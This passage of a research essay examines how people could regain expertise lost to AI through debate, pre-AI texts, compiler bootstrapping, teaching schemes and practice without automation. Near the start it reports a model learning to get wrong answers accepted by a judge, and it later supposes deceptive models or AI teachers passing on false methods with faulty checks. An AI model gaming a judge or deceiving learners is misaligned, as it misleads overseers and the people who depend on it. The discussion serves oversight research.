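Models can also learn to win debates without being right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model to solve mathematics problems and convince a weaker model acting as judge. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to get wrong answers accepted. With a critic arguing against it, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. But in early experiments the critic won almost every debate by writing at great length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but made explanations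 shorter and less careful, which would matter more to a learner than to a judge.

Debate may also become less useful just as people need it more. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate did best, but all four succeeded less often as the stronger system improved. In a society that relies on AI for decades, the gap in ability between AI and people could widen both because AI improves and because people lose expertise.

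### Models that explain themselves

Grandmasters learned new ideas from AlphaZero, but only after researchers had extracted them from the program. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models do more of the teaching themselves. Over a long conversation, the model would infer what someone knows and where they are confused, then choose examples and puzzles just beyond what they can do. The aim is for people to understand the model itself, including any ideas that no human has had.

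The paper proposes this approach but reports no experiment. It acknowledges that the approach depends on a cooperative model and may be unsuitable for a deceptive one. As a partial safeguard, researchers could switch off or strengthen parts of the model during the conversation and ask it to explain what changed. A false explanation would have to fit what the researchers observed. This check is sensible, but only people who know how to examine a model can do it, and they could lose that skill too.

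### Is three teachers' agreement worth anything?

Learners could ask several AI systems and believe only what they all agree on. Suppose three systems each give a wrong answer 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together in one in 8,000 cases (0.05³). Three copies of the same model may make all their mistakes together, in which case all three would be wrong 5% of the time, or 400 times as often. Even if only half of each system's mistakes came from a shared cause, all three would be wrong about 2.5% of the time.

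Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The figure for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

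Taking a majority vote among AI models can be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voted on questions about Colombian law. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of them a right answer was available but did not win the vote.

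Learners can compare answers from several models and start by testing the claims on which the models disagree. Agreement between models is only weak evidence that a claim is true. Comparing models may not help against deliberate deception, since models trained in similar ways might mislead people in similar ways.

### Building trust from 357 bytes

Programmers have studied a similar problem for decades. A compiler is a program that turns the code people write into instructions a machine can run, and programmers usually build each new version with an older one. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a secret way in whenever it compiles the login program. When it compiles a new version of the compiler, it makes that version do the same. Its maker can then remove all of this from the written code, and it will still reappear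 in each new version.

An AI teacher could teach a profession a false method together with a faulty way of checking it. People who learned both would pass them on to their own students. Reviewers of the lessons wouldn't find the flaw, because they would have learned the same faulty check.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes how to test a suspect compiler with a second, unrelated one. A programmer uses the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code, then uses the resulting program to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the final program should match it bit for bit. The second compiler can be slow, crude and even untrustworthy in other ways, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick.

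The comparison works because compilers can give exactly the same output every time. Two honest teachers never give identical lessons, so a difference between their lessons proves much less. Wheeler's test also shows only that a program matches its source code, and somebody still has to read and understand that code.

Other programmers have tried to start from a program small enough to read in full. GNU Guix, a free system for building and installing software, begins with a 357-byte program that turns pairs of typed digits and letters into bytes. People can check it by hand because its written form corresponds to the program byte for byte. This program builds a slightly more capable one, which builds the next, and so on up to a compiler for the widely used language C. More than 22,000 software packages are now built starting from the 357-byte program, according to GNU Guix's *The Full-Source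 Bootstrap*.

People could relearn a science in much the same way, starting with what they can measure themselves and using each result to test the next. A student who has checked a thermometer against melting ice and boiling water can use it to test what an AI says about a chemical reaction. But someone has to understand every step, because a single gap would mean taking the AI's word again. Experienced programmers built the Guix chain, and it still runs on processors that its users can't inspect. The chain shows that people can read the code their programs came from, but not that the code is harmless.

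### The German rocket specialists

People have learned from human experts they didn't trust. After the Second World War, Soviet engineers went to Germany to study the V-2 missile and worked there with German specialists for almost a year and a half. In October 1946 Soviet soldiers rounded up about 300 rocket specialists without warning and took them to the Soviet Union with their families.

Many of them ended up on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake north of Moscow. RussianSpaceWeb describes a secret order from August 1946 that created a branch of the main rocket institute there, to employ the Germans while keeping them away from the institute's other work. Meanwhile, Soviet teams worked on their own designs, which they could compare with the German proposals.

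They could also test what they had learned by launching rockets, so they did not have to wait years to see their failures. The first V-2 they assembled, from German-made parts, flew in October 1947, according to War on the Rocks. The early launches went badly, and at least one rocket strayed as far as 180 kilometres from its path. These failures were expensive, and because of them the programme kept relying on the Germans, especially for guidance.

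By mid-1948 most of the Germans were on the island, where they designed improved missiles. None of their proposals got past preliminary design, and the Soviet authorities gave them less and less to do. By 1953, when the authorities ordered most of them home, they had been out of rocket work for years.

The Soviets had reasons besides distrust for keeping the Germans apart. Boris Chertok, a Soviet engineer who favoured bringing them over, told Smithsonian Magazine that his friend Sergei Korolev, the future leader of the Soviet space programme, saw them as potential competitors. The authorities also wanted to protect their secrets, and the West did get most of its information about Soviet rocketry in the 1950s by interviewing Germans who had gone home, according to Siddiqi's *Soviet rocket man was known in West* (2008).

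The case suggests that people can learn from experts they don't trust if they can test the results quickly. But the Soviet learners were already engineers, and Chertok's account suggests that they learned a great deal while working beside the Germans, before the isolation began. Isolating a teacher makes manipulation harder, but it also hinders the passing on of tacit knowledge, which usually takes shared work. The Soviet engineers could also judge German designs because they could do similar work themselves. People who had let AI do their engineering for two generations would lack the skills to judge its designs this way.

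### Texts and data from before AI

People would also have books, papers and measurements from before AI did the work. A surgery textbook from 2010 may be wrong or out of date, but no AI wrote it to mislead readers. Printed copies in many libraries are especially valuable because they are harder to alter unnoticed than files in an archive that AI systems manage.

Learners could test an AI teacher by comparing its answers with old textbooks. If the AI gives false answers to 1% of questions and learners check 300 randomly chosen answers, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of catching at least one false answer. If it gives a false answer only once in 10,000 questions, the chance is about 3%. An AI that could tell which questions the old books cover might answer those honestly and mislead people only about the rest.

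Old data can be even more useful than old conclusions, because people can reanalyse it themselves. Data on rare events is especially useful because it takes so long to collect again. For example, it would take decades to replace the accident records of the world's early reactors.

But old texts aren't fully independent of AI. Models were trained on many of the same books, so a mistake in a book may also appear in an AI's lesson. The books also leave out tacit knowledge, such as where to put the capacitor in Collins's laser. An AI might be able to supply this detail, and learners could check it without trusting the AI by moving the capacitor and seeing whether the laser worked.

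## How would losing many kinds of expertise at once change the answer?

People who have rebuilt lost expertise in recent decades got help from industries that had never stopped operating. The Fogbank team could turn to three weapons laboratories, the accounting firm AccComp could turn to its old software vendor, and Barrow's submarine builders could turn to an American company. All of them could also buy steel, hire graduates and order test equipment, which nobody counted as help because these things were always available.

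If AI did most skilled work for decades, this help might disappear along with the skill, and rebuilding would take longer than it did in those cases. Post-Roman Britain, the closest case to losing many crafts at once, took centuries to recover some of them. But unrealistic schedules and budget cuts caused part of the delay in the modern cases, and a society that treated recovery as an emergency might avoid both.

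The early history of penicillin shows how much a new industry depends on existing ones. In February 1941, doctors in Oxford treated a policeman's severe infection with penicillin from mould their colleagues had grown in ceramic vessels modelled on bedpans. He improved, but the supply ran out and he died. By the Normandy landings of June 1944, American companies were making enough for the Allied wounded. They did this in about three years partly because some of them already grew moulds to make other chemicals, such as citric acid, and because they could buy tanks, pumps and solvents from firms that were still in business.

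### From a hospital pharmacy to a power station

Suppose a hospital wants to treat pneumonia without relying on AI at any stage. It needs doctors who can diagnose the disease, and it needs antibiotics. Drug factories make many antibiotics by growing a mould or bacterium in steel tanks, then extracting and purifying the drug with solvents and acids. These come from chemical plants, whose operators use control software to keep temperatures and pressures steady. That software runs on chips, and chip factories need very pure gases and an uninterrupted power supply. Power companies also need control software and chips, as well as transformers, which change the voltage. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), transformers can take years to replace.

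Some industries in this chain depend on each other. Chip factories need chemicals from plants that themselves need chips, so people who had lost expertise in both could not fully restore either industry before the other.

Old equipment would let people avoid this problem for a while. A chemical plant may run for years on the chips and spare controllers it has. A hospital might have a few weeks' supply of a drug, while a transformer can last for decades, so each link in the chain has its own time limit, *E*. People could recover the most urgent skills first, provided somebody understood the chain well enough to identify them.

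The total rebuilding time depends on how much of the work people can do at the same time. If five industries each take ten years to relearn and none has to wait for another, people could restore all five in ten years. If each has to wait for the one before it, they would need fifty. The chance that every industry is ready in time also falls as the number of industries grows. If each has a 90% chance, independently of the others, the chance that all are ready is 59% for five industries and 12% for twenty.

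Going back to older methods can shorten the chain of expertise that people would need to recover. Before factories had computers, workers read gauges and turned valves by hand, and a chemical plant that went back to this could do without most of its chips. It would probably produce less and have more accidents, and workers would have to relearn how to run it by hand.

Some infrastructure already depends on software whose makers can no longer support it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe critical systems that run software years or decades out of date. Operators may be unable to stop a system long enough to update it, or other equipment may work only with the old version. Sometimes the developer has gone out of business.

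### Could people ever switch the systems off?

Hendrycks and colleagues think dependence on AI could become permanent. In their account, companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that accept it. Once AI speeds up competition, companies need it to keep up, and eventually it manages supply chains too complicated for any person to run. By then, essential infrastructure and markets "cannot be disentangled from AI without risking collapse", and people have lost the skills to take charge again. Hendrycks and colleagues call this irreversible entanglement and compare it to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm.

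The comparison with a power grid supports only part of the claim. A country can't do without its grid for a year, but engineers replace the grid piece by piece while it runs. The harm from a sudden shutdown doesn't show whether people could withdraw gradually, and Hendrycks and colleagues give no example of a society that tried to and failed. Their point about lost skills is more worrying, because even gradual replacement takes engineers who understand grids.

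Whether people can still rely on AI during the recovery could matter as much as how many skills they have lost. If the AI systems keep working, people can relearn one industry at a time while AI runs the others. People relearning how to make antibiotics could get their solvents and electricity from AI-run plants, much as the penicillin companies got theirs from plants that people ran. Each recovery would look more like the single-industry cases, although the learners would have no human experts in neighbouring industries to consult. If the systems failed suddenly, or people didn't trust them even to keep the power on, they would have to recover the whole supply chain at once.

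People who took over would probably also have to simplify the economy, since nobody would ever have managed such complicated supply chains without AI. They could use fewer suppliers and keep larger stocks, which would cost more.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask whether people could take back delegated work in practice. An organisation might have the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, but no other way to do the work. They argue that this isn't inevitable, because independent fallback systems, experts who have kept their skills, and transition procedures that staff have tested can all make it easier to stop using the system. Asking whether people could take back the work in practice is a sensible test, but the paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't measure how well any of these precautions work.

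Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that backups can fail together. A hospital with two drug suppliers is hardly safer if both depend on the same power grid or AI model. The number of backups matters less than what they depend on. One failure can also delay the repair of another, as when a communications breakdown holds up repair crews. A recovery plan may even rely on the infrastructure it is supposed to replace.

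Their standard of proof for permanence is stricter than Hendrycks and colleagues'. A society that hasn't recovered by a certain date may still recover later, so anyone who calls a loss irreversible has to explain what would keep blocking recovery. A loop like the one between chips and chemicals could do this, but only if people couldn't get started with old equipment, stocks or simpler methods.

### Would people resist in time?

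People might never let many kinds of expertise be lost at once. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for leaving out conflict. In his view, these accounts describe forces that speed up the loss of control but none that slow it down, and they treat people as onlookers. He expects some people to organise against AI and others, whose livelihoods depend on it, to defend it. He also expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and institutions differ. As a result, history could branch, reverse or change course suddenly.

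This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which people notice that they are losing their skills and do nothing. But Jedlička's historical examples are not very encouraging. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, but he acknowledges that the direct effects of such revolts were often brief. He has more hope for today's workers, because many whose jobs are threatened by AI are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI.

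A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Radiologists who still read scans could refuse to train their replacements or insist that hospitals keep some of the work for people, but they would have much less to withhold after twenty years of only approving an AI's reports. Resistance is therefore most useful while firms still have practitioners and before they stop training new ones in the expectation that AI will take over.

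Once the skills are gone, a political victory wouldn't be enough to restore them. A government could ban AI from operating theatres in a day, but training surgeons would take much longer. A violent conflict could make things worse by destroying the systems before people were ready to replace them, which would shorten *E* without shortening *R*. More people would also have a reason to defend AI, because if a country's hospitals couldn't function without it, almost everyone who might get ill would depend on it.

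Jedlička accepts that change can become hard to reverse, though he doesn't discuss lost work skills. He describes how sunk costs and routines can lock a society into a technology, and says a government that suppresses an uprising may permanently set its society's path. He also allows that people could permanently lose control of AI.

His most far-reaching argument is that countries differ, so those that adopt AI late or keep certain work for people could teach the others. But a country that kept its surgeons might still have bought its drugs and chips from AI-run industries, so perhaps no single country would have people who understood the whole supply chain.

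### Training a million people

Teaching can spread a skill quickly. Suppose a profession needs a million experts and has 1,000 left. Each of them trains three apprentices over five years. Then all of them, including the former apprentices, train three more each over the next five years. The number of experts quadruples each round, so after *n* rounds it is the starting number multiplied by 4ⁿ.

| Years | Starting with 1,000 experts | Starting with 10 experts |
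| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4,000 | 40 |
| 15 | 64,000 | 640 |
| 25 | 1,024,000 | 10,240 |
| 35 | – | 163,840 |
| 45 | – | 2,621,440 |

The profession passes a million experts after 25 years if it starts with 1,000, and after 45 years if it starts with only ten. Losing 99% of the remaining experts therefore delays recovery by another 20 years, which is serious but far from permanent.

The calculation ignores retirement, but retirement makes little difference if the old experts can teach even one round of apprentices first. If all 1,000 retired after training three apprentices each, there would still be 768,000 experts after 25 years and more than three million after 30.

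Uneven quality among apprentices matters more. If only one apprentice in three became good enough to practise and teach, the number of experts would double in each round instead of quadrupling. It would then take 50 years to reach a million experts starting from 1,000, and 85 years starting from ten.

Somebody also has to do the profession's work while new experts are training. In the faster case, the profession has 256,000 experts after 20 years, a quarter of what it needs, and they are about to take on 768,000 apprentices. If teaching takes half their time, they can do only an eighth of the work. AI systems would have to do the rest, or people would have to go without.

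A society that had lost many skills would face this shortage in all of them at once. If a hundred professions of this size trained people on the same schedule, they would need nearly 77 million apprentices in the final five years. Other people would have to feed these apprentices and pay for their training. The professions would also depend on each other for equipment. Trainee chemists, for example, can't learn much without glassware, reagents and a working laboratory.

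The calculation doesn't apply if no experts are left, because zero multiplied by four is still zero. People would first have to reinvent enough of the skill to produce a competent teacher. A society that had lost expertise in a hundred professions might still have a few thousand experts in some of them and none in others, and the professions with none could delay recovery in the rest.

### Rebuilding after a catastrophe

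Some researchers have considered an even larger loss, in which a nuclear war or pandemic kills most people and the survivors have to rebuild technological society. Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge* explains how they might do it, starting with farming, soap and charcoal. Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?* (2022) builds on his work to estimate how long rebuilding would take. Dartnell supervised her research, which she drafted in 2019 and 2020 and published with a warning that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong.

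Rodriguez is optimistic mainly because survivors could build on what was left. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and she thinks around 80,000 of them are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where books last longest. Survivors could also use leftover objects and materials. Developing the first precise metal screw thread took two or three centuries, but someone who found a good screw could use it to make many more. In the 1980s a machinist built a whole metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal.

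Survivors could also build simple tools and use them to make better ones. For example, they could build a rough kiln from bricks fired over wood, then use it to fire stronger bricks for a better kiln. A society with a loop in its supply chain could look for a similarly simple tool to start from.

In her best-case estimate, survivors whom the catastrophe had set back to hunting and gathering would regain an industrial society in 100 to 3,700 years. Her pessimistic estimate is 1,000 to 33,000 years. She starts from guesses about how long industrialisation would take if history ran again, then multiplies several guesses about how much faster it would go the second time:

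| What survivors would have | Effect on the speed of recovery |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer natural resources, but leftover equipment | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge from books and memory | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Inherited institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Possible hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Together these make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast as the first time. But most of the improvement comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, and Rodriguez calls her estimate of their effect very speculative. Without that effect, recovery would be between half as fast and nine times as fast. Her optimism about libraries contributes much less, since she expects knowledge to double the speed at most.

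She also puts the chance that humanity would recover at between 97% and 99.99%. She assumes that people could finish rebuilding, so this is only the chance that no natural disaster would wipe them out first. With a much more cautious assumption about natural disasters, the lowest figure falls to 32%.

Rodriguez thinks she may have overestimated what people can learn from books and objects, and that some critical skills may depend on tacit knowledge. Like Henrich, she expects small groups to lose skills over time. Between writing her draft and publishing it, she came to think permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder. Others think she is too pessimistic. One reader commented that in most cases survivors would be well into twentieth-century technology within ten years, but nobody has the data to settle the disagreement.

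A society that depended on AI would be better off than these survivors. It would have nearly all its libraries, and with billions of possible learners it could avoid the problem of small groups. Its laws, universities and scientific habits might still exist, although people who had handed science over to AI might keep the institutions but lose the habits.

A society that had long relied on AI would be worse off in some ways than the survivors of a catastrophe. Rodriguez expects recovery to become much harder once everyone who remembers how things worked has died. Some survivors of a catastrophe would have run power stations or chemical plants a few months earlier, but after forty years of relying on AI, there might be nobody who had ever run one. The surviving books might also describe machines that nobody had used for decades, and there might be no books explaining the AI-designed machines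 in use.

The largest difference is how long people could wait. If a catastrophe killed 99% of people and left the warehouses standing, each survivor would have a hundred times as much stored food, fuel and medicine as before. Once they could feed themselves, they could take centuries to relearn chemistry. A society of eight billion people whose AI systems stopped would have the same stocks but a hundred times as many people using them. Many of them would cope badly. An interviewee in The MIT Press Reader's *The Collapse Is Coming. Will Humanity Adapt?* says that typical students from Toronto, left in a wilderness park a few hours north of the city, would be dead within 48 hours. He is probably exaggerating, but most city dwellers depend on deliveries of food and clean water.

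Rodriguez's long estimates therefore don't show whether such a society would survive the first few years. In a separate post, which she describes as a first step and not decisive, she considers whether a collapse could lead to extinction within decades. The best reason for hope about the first few years is that the most important protections are simple. She attributes many of the gains in life expectancy since 1800 to measures such as toilets, handwashing, antibiotics and a drink of sugar, salt and clean water for people with diarrhoea. Apart from antibiotics, people could manage most of these without chips or much specialised skill, and these measures would save more lives than an early attempt to rebuild hospital medicine.

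If the machines keep running, this deadline doesn't apply, and people have more to work with than any survivor of a catastrophe would. But they would still need a reason to begin, because they could always put off relearning for another year, while survivors have to relearn to feed themselves.

People might also lack practice at recovering. A forum post, *How long until recovery after collapse*, discusses research on population declines in early societies. Most of the declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and societies that had been through more declines tended to recover faster. These were declines in population, not skill, and the societies that recovered faster may have differed in other ways. But if experience of disruption helps people recover, a society whose AI had worked without interruption for decades would have little such experience.

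## What keeps expertise recoverable while AI does the work?

People could practise working without AI before they need to. They could also rebuild things on a schedule, record what experts know or pay for spare capacity. Governments, companies and religious institutions have tried all of these to protect other skills, but they have rarely checked whether those skills survived.

### Pilots who fly by hand

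Airlines have spent decades trying to preserve pilots' manual flying skills while automation does most of the flying. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, asked them to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand when conditions allow, and sometimes the entire flight. It also advised against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) repeats the advice on quotas, which suggests nobody knows how much practice a pilot needs.

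The advice isn't binding, and airlines have followed it unevenly. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reports that, of nine randomly chosen airlines visited, two discouraged hand-flying in normal conditions. One allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, which its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, encountered. The FAA hadn't checked whether its 2013 request had increased hand-flying.

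European airlines differ just as much. According to *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), by the European regulator EASA, some require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA is more cautious than the FAA about practice on commercial flights. It wants airlines to monitor flight data for any loss of precision, because practice could make a flight less safe.

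Some practice may also preserve the wrong skill. The American auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Using only basic instruments, they averaged between 2.4 and 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the 4 needed to meet the FAA's standard. When pilots fly by hand, they often still follow a flight director, a display that shows them how to steer, so they get more practice at moving the controls than at working out where the aircraft should go.

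The FAA has more power over training. It gave airlines until 2019 to make pilots practise stall recovery and hand-flown arrivals and departures. But the 2022 guidance warns that pilots know many of the exercises so well that the results may not reflect their real skill. It recommends surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out with no flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers.

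Pilots seem to accept that they need practice. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations*, an aviation safety advisory, reports a survey whose 5,650 respondents said overall that people can lose manual flying skills without regular practice. But pilots have a reason not to practise when someone is watching. A pilot who conducts evaluations for the FAA told auditors that most pilots turn on the autopilot as soon as they can, to reduce the risk of a mistake.

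### The Navy returns to the stars

The US Navy let celestial navigation lapse and then revived it. Navigators used to find a ship's position by measuring the angles of stars with a sextant, until satellite navigation (GPS) made this seem unnecessary. The Naval Academy dropped its full course in 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times article *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015). Arneson's *Charting a New Course* (2015) gives 2006 as the year the subject left the Academy, so some teaching may have continued after 1998. The Navy also stopped training the fleet in 2006, but resumed training for ships' navigators in 2011. The Academy began teaching the subject again in 2015, partly because of worries about cyberattacks.

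The Naval Academy had help from the Merchant Marine Academy in New York, which had never stopped teaching celestial navigation and shared its materials. The Naval Academy also still had its sextants and could use a standard textbook. As with AccComp's accountants, the lost skill was still available elsewhere.

A private group tried to preserve celestial navigation and failed. A retired Navy captain set up the Navigation Foundation in the early 1980s to keep in contact with people who had taught the subject, because training many new navigators would be hard, according to KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. The foundation had more than 500 navigators at its peak, but it disbanded in 2002 because the old navigators had died. The Merchant Marine Academy was still training new ones at that time.

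The Naval Academy revived celestial navigation on a small scale, adding three hours on the subject to an existing course, with slides, homework and tests. Nearly 600 students a year also encountered it on summer cruises, and the sailing team used it in a race to Bermuda. Three hours can teach the principles, but a student would need much more practice to fix a ship's position reliably from a moving deck. Even a skilled navigator may only get within 1.5 miles, while GPS is accurate to within feet. The Navy has not published test results showing how many graduates could navigate a ship this way.

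### Rebuilding on a schedule

The Ise shrine in Japan is the best-known example of keeping a craft in use on a schedule. Carpenters rebuild its main wooden halls on neighbouring plots about every twenty years, a practice that tradition dates to 690. Other craftspeople make new textiles, swords and ornaments for the shrine. Someone who apprentices at 20 can take a leading role at 40 and advise at 60, so each rebuilding can bring three generations together. The 2013 rebuilding cost roughly ¥55 billion (more than $500 million at the time). Preparations for the next one, in 2033, began in 2025.

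The schedule lapsed during the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, when the government could no longer collect the tax that paid for the work. Builders renewed the outer shrine in 1434 but not again until 1563, and the inner shrine went unrenewed from 1462 to 1585. The work resumed when Buddhist nuns raised money for it, and the warlords Oda Nobunaga and Toyotomi Hideyoshi later contributed.

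Nobody alive in 1563 could have worked on the shrine's previous full rebuilding. But the priests had records that included some of the buildings' dimensions, and they had put up temporary halls and made repairs between the two rebuildings. Carpenters elsewhere in Japan had also kept building wooden temples and shrines. Historians think the interruption made the new layout less accurate, and that later builders partly corrected it from the records.

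Ise is therefore good evidence that regular work can pass on a skill for centuries, but also that the schedule depends on someone paying for it. People still wanted the same building from Ise's carpenters, an advantage that many professions would lack. Surgeons who repeated a 2026 operation every twenty years would preserve a technique that patients might no longer need.

### Recording experts before they retire

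Recording experts costs much less than building a new shrine. Over eight years, staff at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory have made more than 100 videos in which colleagues, many of them close to retirement, explain their work (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). Ron Cosimi, a former test director, says that people who worked on nuclear tests were too busy to write down what they knew, and that much of that knowledge disappeared after testing stopped.

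The laboratory also uses production records from Rocky Flats, the closed Colorado factory that made thousands of plutonium pits and documented every process in detail. Managers say these records help them make better decisions about pit production. This is more encouraging than the Fogbank case, in which the makers left few records. But the evidence comes from the laboratory's own magazine, and no independent evaluation has measured how much time or money the records saved.

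Videos and documents also leave out whatever the experts never noticed, such as the impurity in Fogbank, and beginners who learn from them alone have no one to correct their mistakes. Having a beginner attempt the work using only these records could help find such gaps while the expert is still available to explain what went wrong.

Los Alamos supplements its recordings with courses. The most intensive takes 10 to 15 staff at a time, who study for up to 20 hours a week for three years, or about 3,000 hours each. Even so, a physicist there says it takes five to ten years to become truly productive in weapons design physics.

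The laboratory has begun using AI to search its archive, which creates a new dependence. Staff calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue eight decades of documents, so language models now summarise and index them. The search tool returns the original documents instead of writing its own answer, which is a sensible precaution. But if people stopped trusting the AI, they would also need an index they could use without it.

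### Idle plants and small orders

Governments sometimes pay to keep a factory ready for emergencies. In 2012 the American government began funding Emergent BioSolutions, a drug company, to prepare a plant in Baltimore for making vaccines in a pandemic. In early 2021, up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine were lost after workers there contaminated them with material from another company's vaccine. A 2022 congressional report found that the plant's quality problems had led to the loss of nearly 400 million doses in all, and criticised its inexperienced staff and high turnover. The government had paid for a building and equipment, but not for a workforce that regularly made vaccines on that scale.

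Small, continuing orders keep people working as well as preserving the plant, which is why RAND advised spacing submarine orders evenly. In 2012 and 2013, Congress provided nearly half a billion dollars for Abrams tank upgrades that the Army said it didn't need. Supporters argued that closing the plant in Lima, Ohio, would scatter its welders and suppliers, though politicians also wanted to protect local jobs. The plant was still running when Poland ordered 250 tanks in 2022. This doesn't prove that the earlier orders were worth the money, because the Army might have been able to reopen the plant in time.

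### Practising with the AI switched off

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes similar precautions for people who supervise AI. It recommends that they regularly do the underlying work without AI, and that they alternate between doing the same task with and without it. They could also write down their own decision before seeing the AI's. Employers could plant known errors in the AI's output and give anyone who misses them a break or more training. The paper warns that this is a form of surveillance, which employers might misuse to judge performance. Planted errors would also test whether someone can check the work, but not whether they can do it.

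The paper doesn't test any of these proposals. In the closest trial, Bastani and colleagues found that tutors that withhold answers did less harm to pupils than an ordinary chatbot. But those pupils were still learning mathematics, and no published trial seems to have tested whether regular drills without AI keep experienced professionals competent over several years.

Requiring some unaided work may not be enough. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If the drop reflects lost skill, doing almost half the work themselves didn't prevent it. Park, Kim and Han modelled a smaller compulsory share, of 20% or 40%.

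Practice without AI can also lead to worse results, and the Norwegian colonoscopy trial gives a rough idea of how much worse. If the less experienced doctors did a fifth of their examinations unaided, they would miss polyps in between 6 and 15 more patients per 1,000 than if they always used AI. The lower figure assumes that they would perform unaided as they did after the trial withdrew the AI, and the higher figure assumes that they would perform as they did before they had it. The experienced doctors did no better with AI, so hospitals could keep their experts in practice with little or no harm to patients, but training beginners without AI would lead to more missed polyps.

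Doctors could partly avoid this problem by making their own decision before consulting the AI. A radiologist could record a diagnosis and then let the AI check the scan, so the patient would benefit from both readings. This takes longer, and the radiologist might be less careful, expecting the AI to catch mistakes. It is also harder in colonoscopy, where the doctor has to notice the growth during the examination.

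A hospital that accepts these costs could lose out to competitors, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect, but a rule that binds every hospital would remove most of the disadvantage within a country. The FAA's training rules work this way, since no American airline can save money by skipping them. Such rules don't remove the disadvantage against foreign competitors, so governments may have to pay for the practice.

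Managers might also choose the easiest cases for unaided work, because mistakes on them do the least harm. People would then maintain only the skills needed for work a beginner could do. The FAA's advice to use surprises partly addresses this problem. Hospitals could also choose unaided cases at random, have an expert ready to step in, and use simulators for emergencies too dangerous to practise on patients.

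Someone can adapt very well to AI and still forget how to work without it. Adaptation therefore doesn't ensure that expertise stays recoverable, though some people think these worries will fade as users adapt to AI, as they did to search engines. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* makes a different objection, which is fair as a point about supervision. It argues that a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that they are supposed to authorise.

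### A few teachers or a whole workforce?

The right measure depends mainly on how long people can wait (the time limit *E*). If an autopilot disconnects, the pilots on board have to fly the aircraft immediately, and an expert on the ground is of little use. If a country has ten years to replace an AI system, a few good teachers can train everyone else.

| Measure | Who stays in practice | When they could take over |
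| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-flying and surprise drills | Every pilot | Immediately |
| A share of normal work without AI | Most of a workforce | Immediately, for the kinds of work they practise |
| Small continuing orders | One plant and its suppliers | After expanding production |
| Scheduled rebuilding | A few groups of craftspeople | After training others |
| A small school that keeps teaching | Its teachers and students | After training others |
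| Recordings and documents | Nobody | After people relearn the work |

For slower recoveries, keeping a small group of active teachers is probably better than giving everyone a little practice. In a hypothetical example, giving 1,000 students three hours of navigation practice each would take 3,000 hours and leave none of them able to teach it. The same 3,000 hours would give ten people 300 hours each. If those ten became good enough to teach three-month courses to classes of 20, they could train 800 people a year.

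Such a group is also cheap enough to survive competition. In the earlier calculation, 1,000 experts could build a profession of a million in 25 years. Employing 1,000 people to practise and teach would take only 0.1% of that profession's labour, whereas making everyone spend a fifth of their time working without AI would affect 20% of it. Having everyone practise would still be worthwhile in jobs where people might have to take over without warning.

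A group that preserves expertise has to keep recruiting. The Navigation Foundation disappeared despite having hundreds of experts, whereas one instructor at a school that still taught the subject could help the Navy start again. A very small group might lose its best techniques through imperfect copying, as in Henrich's model, so it would need enough students to find good successors. Keeping teachers in several places would protect the group against a fire or a budget cut at one school.

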